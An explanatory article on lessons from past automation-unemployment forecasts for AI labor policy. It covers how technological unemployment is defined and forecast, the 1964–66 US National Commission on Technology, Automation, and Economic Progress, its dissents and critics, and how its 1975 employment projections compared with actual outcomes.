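# Lessons from past automation-unemployment forecasts for AI labor disruption policy

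## What is technological unemployment, and how is it forecast?

Technological unemployment is unemployment caused by machines or methods that need less labor for the same output. Since the 1930s, governments have asked panels of experts whether it would become lasting and what to do if it did. In the United States, the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress reported on the question in February 1966. Artificial intelligence (AI) has now raised the question again. Forecasts of AI's effect on jobs conflict sharply, partly because forecasters disagree about the future and partly because they often forecast different things.

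The British economist John Maynard Keynes popularized the phrase "technological unemployment" in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). He described it as a new disease in which the discovery of ways to save labor was "outrunning the pace at which we can find new uses for labour". By this definition, a labor-saving invention causes technological unemployment only if new uses for people come along too slowly. Keynes thought this "only a temporary phase of maladjustment", though he did not say how long it might last. Adjustment can take a very long time. Vickers and Ziebarth (2019), in *Lessons for Today from Past Periods of Rapid Technological Change*, note that real wages in Britain did not rise until perhaps the middle of the nineteenth century, a lifetime after the Industrial Revolution began.

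Keynes also distinguished this kind of unemployment from the kind that slumps cause, as his biographer Robert Skidelsky explains in *Labour's Paradise Lost* (2012). In a slump, aggregate demand (total spending on goods and services) falls, and firms lay people off whether or not they have bought new machines. The two kinds are hard to separate in practice because statisticians count a person out of work the same way whatever the cause, and weak spending also slows the creation of the new jobs that displaced workers need.

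### Displacement and the unemployment rate

Displacement occurs when particular workers lose their jobs, whether or not total employment changes. If a bank replaces a hundred clerks with software while a hospital hires a hundred nurses, the number of jobs stays the same, but a hundred clerks are looking for work. The unemployment rate, by contrast, is the share of the labor force (people who have a job or are looking for one) that is without work.

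American figures show that many people can lose their jobs while unemployment stays low. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Worker Displacement* (2026), counted 7.4 million people who lost jobs between January 2023 and December 2025 because their workplace closed or moved, their employer had too little work for them, or their position was eliminated. The survey does not record whether a machine was responsible, so the total combines losses from technology, weak sales, foreign competition and other causes. The national unemployment rate at the end of that period was only 4.4%, according to the Bureau's *The Employment Situation* (2026).

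Among displaced workers, 19.3% were unemployed in January 2026 and a further 13.1% had left the labor force. The official unemployment rate excludes people who have left the labor force, including those who gave up looking for work. Calculated that way, the rate among displaced workers was about 22%, five times the national rate. Some had lost their jobs only weeks before, so part of the gap is just the ordinary time it takes to find work. Still, the national rate can be low even when many workers are displaced.

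### How an economy can offset lost jobs

Economists have argued since the early nineteenth century about the forces that create new work when machines take over old work. Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz (2025), in *New Technologies and Employment*, survey these forces and how each can fail.

Lower prices are the most familiar way that jobs lost to automation are replaced. A firm that needs less labor has lower costs, and if it faces competition, it will cut its prices. Customers then buy more of its product or spend the money they save on something else, and either choice creates work. But a firm with few rivals can keep the savings as profit, and customers may already have as much of the product as they want or may put off spending because they are worried about the future. Because firms keep introducing new methods, a lag between each round of job losses and the spending that offsets it is enough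 to cause persistent unemployment, even if every round is eventually offset.

Savings that firms do not pass on as lower prices become profits or higher pay, which support jobs once people spend or invest the money. They may not do so quickly, and the investment may go into equipment that needs few workers. There is little evidence on this channel. *Technology and jobs* (2022), a systematic review of 127 studies, found only 33 that examined technology's effect on real incomes, and few of those measured price changes.

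Two other offsets are weaker. Building the new machines creates jobs, but a machine pays for itself only if the labor used to build it costs less than the labor it replaces. Unemployment may also lower wages until employers want to hire again, but lower-paid workers spend less, and employers who expect poor sales do not hire.

New products look more promising, and even Karl Marx accepted that they create jobs. The automobile created a great many. But new products also replace old ones, as the smartphone did with cameras and music players, and Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz observe that the home computer created far fewer jobs than the car.

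Existing industries can also acquire new tasks for people to do. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, built a model around this idea. They start from an identity:

Wage bill = value added × labor share

An industry's wage bill is the total its employers pay for labor. It equals value added, which is the worth of the industry's production minus the materials and services it buys in, multiplied by the labor share, which is the fraction of value added that goes to workers. Automation raises value added because firms replace labor with something cheaper, but it lowers the labor share because machines now do some of what people did. Suppose an industry's labor share falls from 60% to 55%. If value added grows by 10%, the wage bill rises by about 0.8%, but if value added grows by only 5%, the wage bill falls by nearly 4%. Automation that raises productivity only a little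 can therefore be worse for workers than automation that raises it a lot. Acemoglu and Restrepo's example is automated customer service, which displaced human agents without, in their judgment, making firms much more productive.

New tasks push the labor share back up. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that automation reduced American labor demand by 0.48% a year between 1947 and 1987, while new tasks raised it by 0.47%. Between 1987 and 2017, the loss grew to 0.7% a year and the gain shrank to 0.35%. They inferred these effects from changes in each industry's labor share, after allowing for changes in the cost of labor and capital, and treated a fall as automation and a rise as new tasks. Anything else that shifts the labor share, such as firms' growing power to raise prices, could therefore affect the estimates, although Acemoglu and Restrepo found support for them in separate measures of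 automation.

These offsets are not guaranteed, and the evidence across whole economies is mixed. In an earlier study of 1960 to 1988, Vivarelli found that technological change was associated with higher employment in the United States, while in Italy the offsets did not make up for the direct job losses. Horst Feldmann studied 21 industrial countries and found that innovation tended to raise unemployment for a time but not in the long run. Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz conclude that the full reabsorption of displaced workers "cannot be assumed ex ante" (in advance). The economist Fabio D'Orlando argues that existing models and past experience both concern machines that work alongside people and can replace them in only a few tasks, so neither is a guide to machines that could do every task more cheaply. His argument depends on what machines will be able to do and how much they will cost.

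### The lump-of-labor fallacy and its limit

The lump-of-labor fallacy is the belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work, so any work a machine takes over is lost to people. It is a fallacy because the amount of work changes with what people want and can afford. The share of the American workforce employed in food production fell from 41% in 1900 to 2% in 2000 without a comparable rise in unemployment.

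People who make this reply often overstate what it shows. The amount of work is not fixed, but it may not grow by enough, or soon enough. Even if total employment recovers completely, the people who lost the old jobs may not get the new ones, which may be in another region or require skills that would take them years to learn.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' displacement survey gives some idea of how often this happens. Of the 3.3 million Americans who had lost a job they had held for at least three years, 66.1% were working again in January 2026. Among those aged 55 to 64, the figure was 57.3%. Of those who had moved from one full-time job to another and reported their earlier pay, about 49% earned at least as much as before, down from about 62% in the survey two years earlier. These losses had many causes besides technology, and some of these workers will have found jobs since. But the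 losses occurred while unemployment was low, which is the outcome predicted in optimistic forecasts of total employment.

### Four kinds of forecast

A conditional projection estimates what will happen if stated assumptions hold. In *Employment Projections* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that the number of US jobs will grow from 170.3 million in 2025 to 176.2 million in 2035. The bureau says this is not a forecast, since it assumes that the economy will be at full employment in 2035 and that technology and productivity (output per hour worked) will advance much as they have in the past.

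The projection assumes full employment, so if AI made every industry more productive at the same faster rate, the projection would show more output and exactly the same number of jobs. The 5.9 million additional jobs are therefore not evidence that AI will not cause mass unemployment. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, the bureau defends its reliance on history by arguing that employers and workers usually take time to fit new technology into their work. It also warns that its methods would probably not give reasonable results if technology advanced much faster than before.

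Judging a projection of this sort starts with checking its assumptions. If they held and the job count was still wrong, the projection failed. If unemployment in 2035 turns out to be 9%, the projected total will almost certainly be wrong because the assumption was wrong, and it would be more useful to rerun the same method with the actual rate. Still, a method whose assumptions keep failing is of little use to a government, even if its calculations are sound. The projections by occupation are easier to check. The bureau expects office and administrative support to lose 752,100 jobs, or 4%, the steepest decline of any major group, and it advises readers to pay more attention to the direction and relative size of such changes than to the exact numbers.

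Exposure is the share of a job's tasks that a technology could do or speed up. The most widely cited estimate, by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues (2023), is that 80% of American workers have at least 10% of their tasks exposed to large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, and that 19% have at least half exposed. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a task counts as exposed if access to such a tool would at least halve the time it takes without making the result worse. An exposed job may therefore disappear, or it may become more productive and better paid.

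Exposure scores leave out most of the factors that decide between those outcomes. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) points out that the scores are not linked to wages, prices or the cost of investment, and do not show whether firms will adopt the technology. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics now sorts occupations into four groups, from low to very high exposure, and states that these groups are not forecasts of employment, wages, adoption or worker replacement.

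An exposure estimate is correct if the technology can do or speed up the tasks in question, so changes in employment neither confirm nor refute it. These estimates are also unstable. Lund and colleagues describe a study that applied the 2023 scoring rules with three newer AI models as judges and got average exposure figures that differed by a factor of 3.6. They also cite Morgan Frank and colleagues, who found that no single score predicts unemployment risk well, though a weighted combination of several does better.

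When most people hear the word "forecast", they think of a prediction of job losses by a certain date. In 2017 the research firm Forrester estimated that by 2027 automation would eliminate 17% of American jobs and create new ones equal to 10%, a net loss of 7%. This prediction is hard to score, despite having a number and a deadline, because it concerned only the effect of automation. Total employment in the United States grew by 10.9% between 2015 and 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, but that total also reflects population growth and everything else that happened in those years. Scoring the prediction requires an estimate of how many jobs there would have been without the automation, and reasonable people can disagree about that. To be accountable, forecasters should say whether the loss is gross or net, and whether it is a fall in total employment or a shortfall against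 what would otherwise have happened. If the forecast is a probability, judging it requires a record of many such forecasts, which can show whether events the forecaster gave a 30% chance happened about 30% of the time.

An exposure estimate that includes a date is still not a prediction of job losses. The consulting firm McKinsey calculated in 2017 that nearly half of all work activities could be automated by 2055. This estimate describes what is technically possible, so employment could rise or fall in 2055 without contradicting it.

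A scenario describes what would follow if something happened, without saying that it will. Keynes gives one in the second part of his essay, where he supposes, "for the sake of argument", that people a hundred years later are eight times better off, and asks how they would live. He thought they would still want some work and might share it out in a fifteen-hour week. A scenario is not wrong just because its premise fails to come true. Its reasoning is wrong if the premise comes true but the consequences do not, for example if people become eight times richer and still work forty hours a week. Governments that plan with a set of scenarios can also check whether any of them was close enough to what happened for their preparations to be useful.

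## What did the US automation commission of 1964–66 conclude?

The National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress concluded in *Technology and the American Economy* (1966) that weak spending, rather than machines, had kept American unemployment high since the Korean War. Its members expected some people to keep losing their jobs to technology, and they wanted the government to provide work or a minimum income for anyone a strong economy still left out. Fourteen members signed the report, including union leaders and the heads of IBM and Texas Instruments, though several added objections.

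### Why Congress wanted a commission

In 1953, as the Korean War ended, 2.9% of the American labor force was unemployed. The rate then rose in each recession and fell only partway back in each recovery. By May 1961 it had reached 7.1%, according to the economics blog Conversable Economist. *Time* magazine had run an article on "The Automation Jobless" that February, and in May President John F. Kennedy asked Congress for a program to retrain several hundred thousand workers, many of them in places where machines had made old skills obsolete.

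Congress had first looked into automation in 1955, when jobs were plentiful. A subcommittee held nine days of hearings and published its findings in *Automation and Technological Change* (Joint Committee on the Economic Report, 1955). None of the witnesses, who included three future members of the commission, opposed automation. The subcommittee was most disturbed by a threatened shortage of scientists, technicians and skilled workers. It saw no need for major legislation, since the Employment Act of 1946 already committed the government to promoting high employment. But it warned that prosperity was making the adjustment easier, and said it would have to reconsider if automation was hurting the job prospects of the 750,000 or more people who joined the labor force each year. By 1961 many people thought this had happened.

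Kennedy's Advisory Committee on Labor-Management Policy took up the question next. It had seven members from unions, seven from business, five from the general public and two cabinet secretaries. In January 1962 the committee reported that automation had caused some unemployment, but that the available data could not show how much. Its eleven recommendations included retraining, better unemployment benefits, a stronger public employment service and possible tax cuts if unemployment remained too high. Five union leaders added that if unemployment did not fall substantially in the near future, the country would have to resort to shorter working hours.

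Two members dissented, and the Senate Subcommittee on Employment and Manpower reprinted their comments in *Nation's Manpower Revolution* (1964). Arthur Burns, who had been President Dwight Eisenhower's chief economist, knew of no evidence that technology was a major cause of the recent unemployment. He also warned that more generous benefits could raise unemployment, because some people would take longer to settle on a new job. Henry Ford II pointed out that productivity had lately been growing more slowly than its postwar average, whereas one would expect faster growth if machines were suddenly replacing people. He argued that retraining helps people find jobs but does not meet the need for more jobs. The commission later took a similar view, but it wanted to create jobs by raising spending, while Ford wanted to do so by holding down wages and other costs.

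On March 22, 1964, a group of activists, academics and technologists called the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum on three revolutions, in weapons, in human rights and in "cybernation", the use of computers to run automatic machines. The signers expected an almost unlimited capacity to produce goods with fewer and fewer workers. Most people could then no longer rely on jobs for income, so the signers wanted the government to redistribute income and to build public works, low-cost housing and transit. Robert Heilbroner, an economist who signed, also warned that machines were gradually making human labor redundant, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Automation Anxiety* (2013).

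In February 1964 the executive council of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, declared that automation was displacing thousands of jobs a week and asked Congress for a commission to investigate. The Senate Subcommittee on Employment and Manpower recorded that senators had been proposing one since July 1963, some to help displaced workers and others to apply the results of federal research to the needs of towns and civilian industry. Congress put both subjects into the final law, so the commission made recommendations on air pollution and building codes as well as jobs.

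### The members and their year of work

Johnson signed the law on August 19, 1964, and appointed the commission in December. Howard Bowen, an economist and president of the University of Iowa, chaired it. The only other economist was Robert Solow of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Three members came from unions: Joseph Beirne of the Communications Workers, Albert Hayes of the Machinists and Walter Reuther of the United Automobile Workers. Four came from business: Patrick Haggerty of Texas Instruments, Edwin Land of Polaroid, Philip Sporn of American Electric Power and Thomas Watson Jr. of IBM. Watson dissociated himself from any recommendation involving computers because IBM made and sold them.

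The others were the sociologist Daniel Bell, the labor-law professor Benjamin Aaron, Whitney Young of the National Urban League (a civil rights organization), Anna Rosenberg Hoffman, who headed her own firm, and Robert Ryan, who ran a regional development corporation in Pittsburgh.

The commission met for two days a month from January 1965 and reported in February 1966. Congress had told it to look only ten years ahead. Unemployment, the problem that had led to the commission's appointment, fell from 5.1% when Congress passed the law to 4.0% when the commission finished writing. Congress had cut taxes early in 1964, and the war in Vietnam was adding to government spending. Bowen wrote that these events had not altered the basic recommendations.

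### No sharp break in technical progress

The commission began by rejecting two extreme views: that the United States was about to become so productive that paid employment would be obsolete, and that technology was causing no serious problems. The members knew of no direct way to measure the pace of technological change, so they relied mainly on output per hour worked, reasoning that any change large enough to affect the whole economy would very probably show up there.

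Output per hour in the private economy rose by about 2% a year between 1909 and 1947 and by 3.2% a year between 1947 and 1965. At 2% a year, output per hour doubles in 36 years, and at 3% it doubles in about 24, little more than half a working life. The commission thought this was enough to explain why people felt that everything was changing. But the earlier period included the Depression, and much of the acceleration came from farming. Excluding farming, the rate rose only from 2% to 2.5%.

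The commission concluded that the pace of technological change had increased and might increase further, but that "a sharp break in the continuity of technical progress" had not occurred and was unlikely in the next decade. Its studies of diffusion lags supported this forecast, suggesting that most of the major inventions likely to affect the economy much in that decade were already in commercial development.

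However, output per hour can show a break only after businesses are using new machines on a large scale, so these figures were better evidence about the 1950s than about the 1970s.

### The growth arithmetic

Even without a sharp break, faster productivity growth could have caused the unemployment. The commission's case against this starts with some accounting. If people produce 3% more per hour and the country buys no more than before, employers need about 3% fewer hours of work. If the country buys 3% more, they need as many hours as before. When the labor force is growing, output has to rise further to employ the newcomers, though by a little less if each person works shorter hours. This gives:

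Output growth needed to hold unemployment steady = productivity growth + labor force growth − yearly fall in hours per worker

For the next decade the commission expected productivity growth of about 2.8% a year. This is lower than the 3.2% above because it covers government employees, whose output statisticians measured in a way that showed little or no gain in productivity. The labor force would grow by 1.9% a year for the next five years, as the large postwar generation reached working age, and almost as fast after that. Hours had been falling by 0.3% to 0.4% a year and would probably continue to fall. Taking the larger figure for hours:

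2.8% + 1.9% − 0.4% = 4.3%

With the smaller figure, output had to grow by 4.4% a year to keep unemployment from rising, but the American economy had seldom grown faster than 3.5% for long. At 3.5%, employment would grow by only about 1% a year, and unemployment would rise from 4% to about 8% in five years.

The commission used the same accounting to explain why unemployment rose in the 1950s. Output grew by 5.2% a year between 1947 and 1953 but by only 2.4% a year between 1953 and 1960, while labor force growth rose from about 1% to 1.5%. An extra 0.4 percentage points of output growth a year would have stopped unemployment from rising. The commission blamed "passive public policy", since the government could have cut taxes or spent more.

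These figures imply that productivity grew by less than 2% a year between 1953 and 1960. That is consistent with Ford's observation and makes runaway automation an even less likely cause. It is harder to reconcile with the commission's own remark that productivity was rising faster than usual in the late 1950s.

The accounting alone does not prove that weak demand caused high unemployment. The equation is true by definition, and the commission acknowledged that a change in one term might change the others. For instance, firms may install labor-saving machines faster when sales are growing. The economy's response to the tax cut is better evidence. If automation had made millions of people unemployable, extra spending should have led to labor shortages and higher prices while unemployment stayed high. Instead, unemployment fell by more than a percentage point in about a year and a half, while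 technology continued to advance.

This is good evidence that the unemployment of 1961 was not permanent. But the period was short and a war was adding to demand, so it is weak evidence that the government could keep unemployment low for long without inflation. The commission still wanted unemployment at 3.5% or less by the start of 1967, and its employment projections for 1975 assumed 3%.

By the same arithmetic, a country could also hold down unemployment by slowing productivity growth or cutting working hours. The commission rejected slowing productivity growth as self-defeating, because productivity raises wages and living standards. Johnson had specially asked about working hours, but the members disagreed so widely that they made no meaningful recommendation and decided not to publish their differences.

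### Who loses the job, and who waits longest for another

The commission concluded that technology had much more effect on who was unemployed than on how many people were. In its best-known phrase, "technology eliminates jobs, not work." A machine can eliminate a coal miner's or filing clerk's job, but plenty of other work remains, and employers will hire people to do it if customers or the government will pay for it. The commission therefore regarded displacement as a normal consequence of growth and high general unemployment as a failure of policy.

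The displacement was very large. An average of 3.9 million people were unemployed at any one time in 1964, but 14.1 million were unemployed at some point during the year, and between a third and a half of those had lost their old jobs permanently or indefinitely. Farming had changed the most. Farm productivity rose by 5.7% a year after the war while output rose by only 1.4%, and the number of farm workers fell from 8.2 million in 1947 to 4.8 million in 1964. People who left farming with a good education often did well elsewhere, but too many of the others, the commission wrote, "exchanged rural poverty for an urban ghetto."

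The commission pictured the labor market as a gigantic "shapeup", the line-up from which dock foremen used to pick their crews. Employers ranked job seekers and hired from the front of the line. They might rank by ability, but they also used schooling as a rough filter, and many discriminated by race, sex or age. Total spending in the economy determined how far down the line they hired.

Unemployment figures for 1965 are consistent with the commission's view that the least educated were next in line for jobs and would gain most from a boom. Unemployment fell from 7.6% to 5.9% among workers with eight years of schooling or less, from 4.8% to 4.1% among high school graduates with no further education, and from 1.5% to 1.4% among college graduates. The least educated gained most in proportion as well as in percentage points. A common alternative explanation was that new technology demanded more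 education than the unemployed had, in which case a boom should have created vacancies they could not fill. A single year's figures cannot settle the matter, and they leave out people who had given up looking for work.

The queue is also why the commission did not want to wait for education to cure unemployment. Schooling moves a person up the queue, but if the number of jobs stays the same, somebody else moves down. The share of workers who had finished high school rose from 43.3% in 1952 to 57.5% in 1965, so people without a diploma fell further behind, even where the work had not changed.

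### What the commission recommended

The commission's main remedies also treat the unemployed as a line, with the people employers most want to hire at the front. Higher spending leads employers to hire further down the line, while public service employment starts at the back, with jobs suited to the people employers would choose last. An income floor supports people who cannot or should not work.

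The commission proposed an initial $2 billion for about 500,000 public jobs, which would normally pay at least the federal minimum wage. The program would run for five years and grow each year, depending on earlier experience and the state of the labor market. The commission estimated that hospitals, schools, parks and other services could use 5.3 million people with relatively few skills.

The commission asked Congress to study a negative income tax, under which the Treasury would pay families whose income fell below a set level. Under existing welfare rules, a family generally lost a dollar of benefits for every dollar it earned. A negative income tax could reduce benefits by only part of each dollar earned, so that people still gained by working. Cost estimates for the various proposals ranged from $2 billion to more than $20 billion a year, depending mainly on how high the income floor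 was.

The commission's closing chapter covers much more ground:

| Area | Main recommendation |
|---|---|
| Total demand | Tax and spending policies that continue to reduce unemployment, with particular attention to public investment |
| Public jobs | Public service employment, with the government as employer of last resort |
| Income | A floor under family income, through better wage-related benefits and broader support for families unable to provide for themselves |
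| Education | Extra schooling for disadvantaged children, high school for everyone, 14 years of free public education, and training throughout life |
| Job search | A national computer system to match workers with vacancies |
| Employment service | Federal control of the state-run employment offices, with more staff and money |
| Relocation | A permanent program to help families move out of declining areas |
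| Discrimination | An end to social barriers to employment, special programs to make up for past exclusion, and stronger enforcement of civil rights law |
| Declining regions | Development programs led by the regional Federal Reserve banks, with venture capital and technical institutes |
| Private employers | Study of a fund to insure pensions, and changes to the investment tax credit to encourage help for displaced workers |
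| Community needs | Better health care, transportation, pollution control and housing |
| Government decisions | Wider use of systems analysis, a set of "social accounts" to compare the costs and benefits of policies, and continuous study of national goals |

### The dissents

In their letter to Johnson and Congress, the members said that they agreed with the text in general but that it did not commit each of them to every detail. Three union leaders, Beirne, Hayes and Reuther, joined by Hoffman and Young, thought the analysis was sound on the whole but lacked urgency. They stressed that productivity was growing more than 50% faster than before the war and that labor force growth was about to speed up as well. They agreed that the problems had economic solutions and that the obstacles were political, saying the country could act quickly against a military threat but not against hardship at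 home. In a separate comment, the three union leaders, joined by Bell and Young, called for voluntary national economic planning like that used in Western Europe.

Sporn, joined by Haggerty, complained that the commission gave technology too little credit for American living standards. Sporn saw automation as a continuation of 200 years of progress, not a radical departure. He also objected on his own to several recommendations. He feared that a federal employment service would be uniformly mediocre, and he thought a permanent body to study national goals would give a select elite control of a debate that belonged to the whole country. He called the proposals for declining regions "bromidic". The three union leaders also opposed one of these proposals, which would have put the Federal Reserve in charge of regional development.

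The commissioners disagreed seriously about tone and remedies, but both labor and business members accepted that adequate total demand was the most important condition for adjusting to technological change.

### What critics said

Ben Seligman, a researcher for a retail workers' union who had signed the Triple Revolution memorandum, attacked that idea in Commentary in 1964, before the commission existed. Using much the same arithmetic, he calculated that with productivity growing by 3.6% a year and 60 million people in the private labor force, the economy needed 2.1 million new jobs a year to offset productivity growth and another 1.5 million for young people starting work.

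But Seligman thought a tax cut would do little about long-term unemployment because it was unlikely to create jobs for the people who needed them. Most of the displacement was in mature industries such as steel, cars and clothing, which could meet any likely growth in sales with fewer workers. He added that, counting only full-time jobs, private industry's own efforts accounted for just 5% of the growth in nonfarm employment between 1957 and 1963. Most of the rest came from government, its suppliers and nonprofit institutions.

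The fall in unemployment during 1965, which was greatest among the least educated, counts against Seligman's prediction. But it does not show that displaced miners and steelworkers got the new jobs. The commission admitted that it had no good measure of the distress displacement caused.

In December 1966, a reviewer in The New York Review of Books admired the commission's remedies but not its diagnosis. One of the reviewer's objections was that the commission did not even raise the problem of inflation. Extra spending may create few jobs if firms and unions respond by raising prices and wages, and many recent wage agreements had gone far beyond the 3.2% limit in the government's "guideposts" for restraining wages and prices. The objection was too harsh, since the commission discussed inflation and proposed more training to relieve shortages of skilled labor. But it offered no way to restrain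 wages and prices directly.

The reviewer made the other objection through a fable about horses. The number of horses in the United States rose until 1910, when there were about 20 million. A commission of horses meeting in 1907 might have projected that trend and calculated how much demand would have to grow to keep them all employed. Then cars, trucks and tractors replaced them. Farm output per horse soared because so few horses were left, and no amount of government spending could have saved their jobs. The reviewer argued that the same could happen to people if machines learned to do more and more tasks better and more cheaply. The problem would then be how to divide income between workers and the owners of the machines.

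The fable shows that the growth arithmetic assumes employers need people to produce the extra goods when spending rises. If machines could produce them alone, every increase in spending would also raise output per worker, and the growth rate needed to hold unemployment steady would keep rising ahead of actual growth. The comparison is limited because working horses could do only a few kinds of work, whereas many people who left farming took up other occupations. The commission was also looking only ten years ahead, and nothing in 1966 was close to replacing human labor as the tractor had replaced horses. Bowen wrote that the commission had not tried to deal with the distant future.

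The reviewer was right that the commission paid little attention to how income is divided between workers and owners. But one of its proposals, a minimum income, addressed the danger in the fable. The reviewer noted that payments on the scale of a serious negative income tax could by themselves offset any effect of labor-saving technology on labor's share of income.

Other writers thought people had worried too much about automation. An earlier essay in The New York Review of Books had blamed the high unemployment on slow growth, much as the commission did. Brozen (1966), in *Automation*, mocked forecasts of disaster. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had predicted in 1949 that automation would soon bring "a decade or more of ruin and despair", and 17 years later other people were still expecting it in the near future. Brozen added that many witnesses had repeated the prediction to Congress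 in the mid-1950s, although the Joint Committee on the Economic Report had described witnesses who welcomed automation and worried about a shortage of skilled workers. These failed predictions are a good reason to distrust the next one that comes with a date, but they don't refute the fable of the horses, which gives no date.

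## How accurate were the commission's forecasts?

The National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress overestimated 1975 employment by about 4 million people, mostly because it assumed 3% unemployment, while the actual rate was 8.5% because of a recession. It also overestimated productivity growth and underestimated labor force growth. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) prepared the detailed figures, and its later reviews of its own work show that its economists were consistently much better at identifying which occupations would grow than which would shrink.

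### The projections for 1975

The commission asked BLS to assume that the public and its officials would not let demand grow slowly again. It added that it did not endorse even the 3% unemployment rate used in the calculation. The table compares the resulting projections with BLS's later surveys of households and employers. Employment is in millions, and growth rates are yearly averages for 1965 to 1975.

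| | 1964 | Projected for 1975 | Actual in 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total employment | 70.4 | 88.7 | 84.8 |
| Nonfarm payroll jobs | 58.2 | 75.9 | 76.9 |
| Manufacturing jobs | 17.3 | 19.7 | 18.3 |
| Professional and technical workers | 8.6 | 13.2 | 12.7 |
| Managers | 7.5 | 9.2 | 8.9 |
| Clerical workers | 10.7 | 14.6 | 15.1 |
| Sales workers | 4.5 | 5.8 | 5.5 |
| Craft workers and foremen | 9.0 | 11.4 | 11.0 |
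| Operatives (machine operators, assemblers, drivers) | 12.9 | 14.8 | 12.9 |
| Nonfarm laborers | 3.6 | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| Service workers | 9.3 | 12.5 | 11.7 |
| Farmers and farm workers | 4.4 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Unemployment rate | 5.2% | 3% (assumed) | 8.5% |
| Labor force growth | – | 1.9% | 2.2% |
| Productivity growth, private economy | – | about 3.2% | 2% to 2.5% |

The projected total depended mainly on unemployment being 3%, and actual unemployment was higher. The rest of the calculation can still be checked against the civilian labor force, which grew from 74.5 million in 1965 to 92.6 million in 1975, according to Kutscher (1981), in *New economic projections through 1990*. At 3% unemployment, 89.8 million people would have had jobs in 1975, about a million more than the commission projected. The real gap is nearer 2 million, because the commission counted workers from the age of 14 and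 the later figures start at 16. The commission therefore made two large errors that partly canceled out. It underestimated unemployment, which made its employment figure too high, and it underestimated the size of the labor force, which made the figure too low.

Payroll jobs exceeded the projection even in a recession. That count leaves out farmers, the self-employed and household servants, and it counts a person with two jobs twice, so it can exceed its projection while total employment falls short. Manufacturing had passed 20 million jobs in 1973, more than the commission expected for 1975, before the recession reduced the number. The shortfall in operatives is harder to attribute to the recession. BLS expected nearly 2 million more of them by 1975, but their number did not increase.

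The commission expected productivity to keep growing at about its postwar rate, but productivity in private business grew only 2% to 2.5% a year, and growth slowed further after 1973. The commission was right that growth would not suddenly accelerate, but like nearly everyone else in the debate, it failed to consider a slowdown.

### The women missing from the forecast

The labor force error came almost entirely from the projections for women. In 1965 BLS projected that 40.3% of women aged 25 to 34 would be working or looking for work in 1980. The actual figure was 65.3%, Fullerton reported in *How accurate were projections of the 1980 labor force?* (1982). BLS raised its projection to 46.5% in 1970, 50.2% in 1973 and 57.3% in 1976, but each was still too low. Across all ages, the 1965 projection had about 9 million too few women in the 1980 labor force and 2 million too many men.

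The analysts who made the 1965 and 1970 projections thought that women could not easily combine a job with raising children, and they did not expect the birth rate to fall as far as it did. It fell from a peak of 3.8 children per woman in the late 1950s to below its Great Depression level by 1976. Mothers of young children also became more likely to work. Later marriage, more divorce and more schooling led more women to work too, and Fullerton thought that inflation probably did as well. In 1973 the analysts saw this change but assumed it would slow.

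Fullerton doubted that anyone in 1965 would have believed a forecast of a 25-point rise. A panel that wants officials to take it seriously has a reason to keep its forecasts close to what people already expect, which in this case would have ruled out the correct one.

### The warnings about nonwhite and young workers

The commission's projections came with a warning about nonwhite workers, as official statistics then called them. Their unemployment rate in 1964 was 9.8%, about twice the white rate, and many worked in occupations projected to grow slowly or shrink. The commission calculated that if they held the same share of each occupation in 1975 as in 1964, their unemployment rate would be more than five times the national rate. If they kept moving into better jobs at the recent pace, it would still be about two and a half times the national rate.

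Neither happened. The nonwhite rate in 1975 was about 14%, or 1.6 times the national rate. Recessions lower this ratio by putting many other people out of work, but even in 1973 it was only about 1.8, about the same as in 1964. Perhaps civil rights law and better schooling prevented the worst. The calculation was also crude, since people who cannot find work in one occupation often take it in another. But the ratio is a poor guide to how people fared. The commission's worst case was a nonwhite rate of just over 15% with national unemployment at 3%, and the nonwhite rate nearly reached that level in the 1975 recession.

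The commission also warned that young people's unemployment would get worse relative to everyone else's unless employers changed whom they hired. Young people's relative position did not worsen, but it hardly improved either. Teenage unemployment was about three times the national rate in both 1964 and 1973. In 1975 it reached 20%, a little over twice the national rate.

### Growing jobs and shrinking jobs

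To project employment by occupation, BLS first projects the labor force, subtracts an assumed number of unemployed people, and divides the rest among industries. It then multiplies each industry's employment by a staffing pattern, which is the share of the industry's workers in each occupation, and adds up the results to get a national figure for each occupation. In scheduled airlines, for example, flight attendants made up 25.8% of the workforce in 2019 (Atalay 2020, *How Accurate Are Long-Run Employment Projections?*). Automation affects staffing patterns most directly, since a machine that replaces ticket agents lowers their share of an airline's staff.

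Rosenthal (1999), a senior BLS official, reviewed several decades of this work in *The quality of BLS projections*. One set of projections, closely related to the commission's, covered 1960 to 1975. BLS expected total employment to grow by 33%, and it grew by 31%. Rosenthal called this very accurate, but luck played a part because two errors partly offset each other. BLS expected a civilian labor force of 89.9 million and assumed 3% unemployment, and both figures were too low. With the correct labor force figure and the same unemployment assumption, it would have overestimated employment by 5.9% instead of 2.9%.

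The record for individual occupations was weaker:

| Projection period | Occupations checked | Right direction | Wrong direction | Expected to grow but shrank | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–75 | 76 of 162 | 64 | 12 | 11 | 20.8% |
| 1970–80 | 64 of 160 | 50 | 14 | 12 | 22.4% |
| 1980–90 | 132 of 687 | 107 | 25 | 24 | 21.1% |
| 1984–95 | 348 of 500 | 252 | 96 | 80 | 24.0% |

The average error is the average gap between projected and actual employment in an occupation, regardless of direction. For 1975, it was 11.2% in the largest occupations and 32.4% in those with fewer than 50,000 workers. Across the four periods, employment in 147 occupations moved in the opposite direction from the BLS projection, and BLS had expected 127 of them to grow.

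Some of these misses are less serious than they look. Of the 11 occupations that unexpectedly declined by 1975, BLS had projected growth of less than 10% for six, and seven were so small that the survey figures for them were unreliable.

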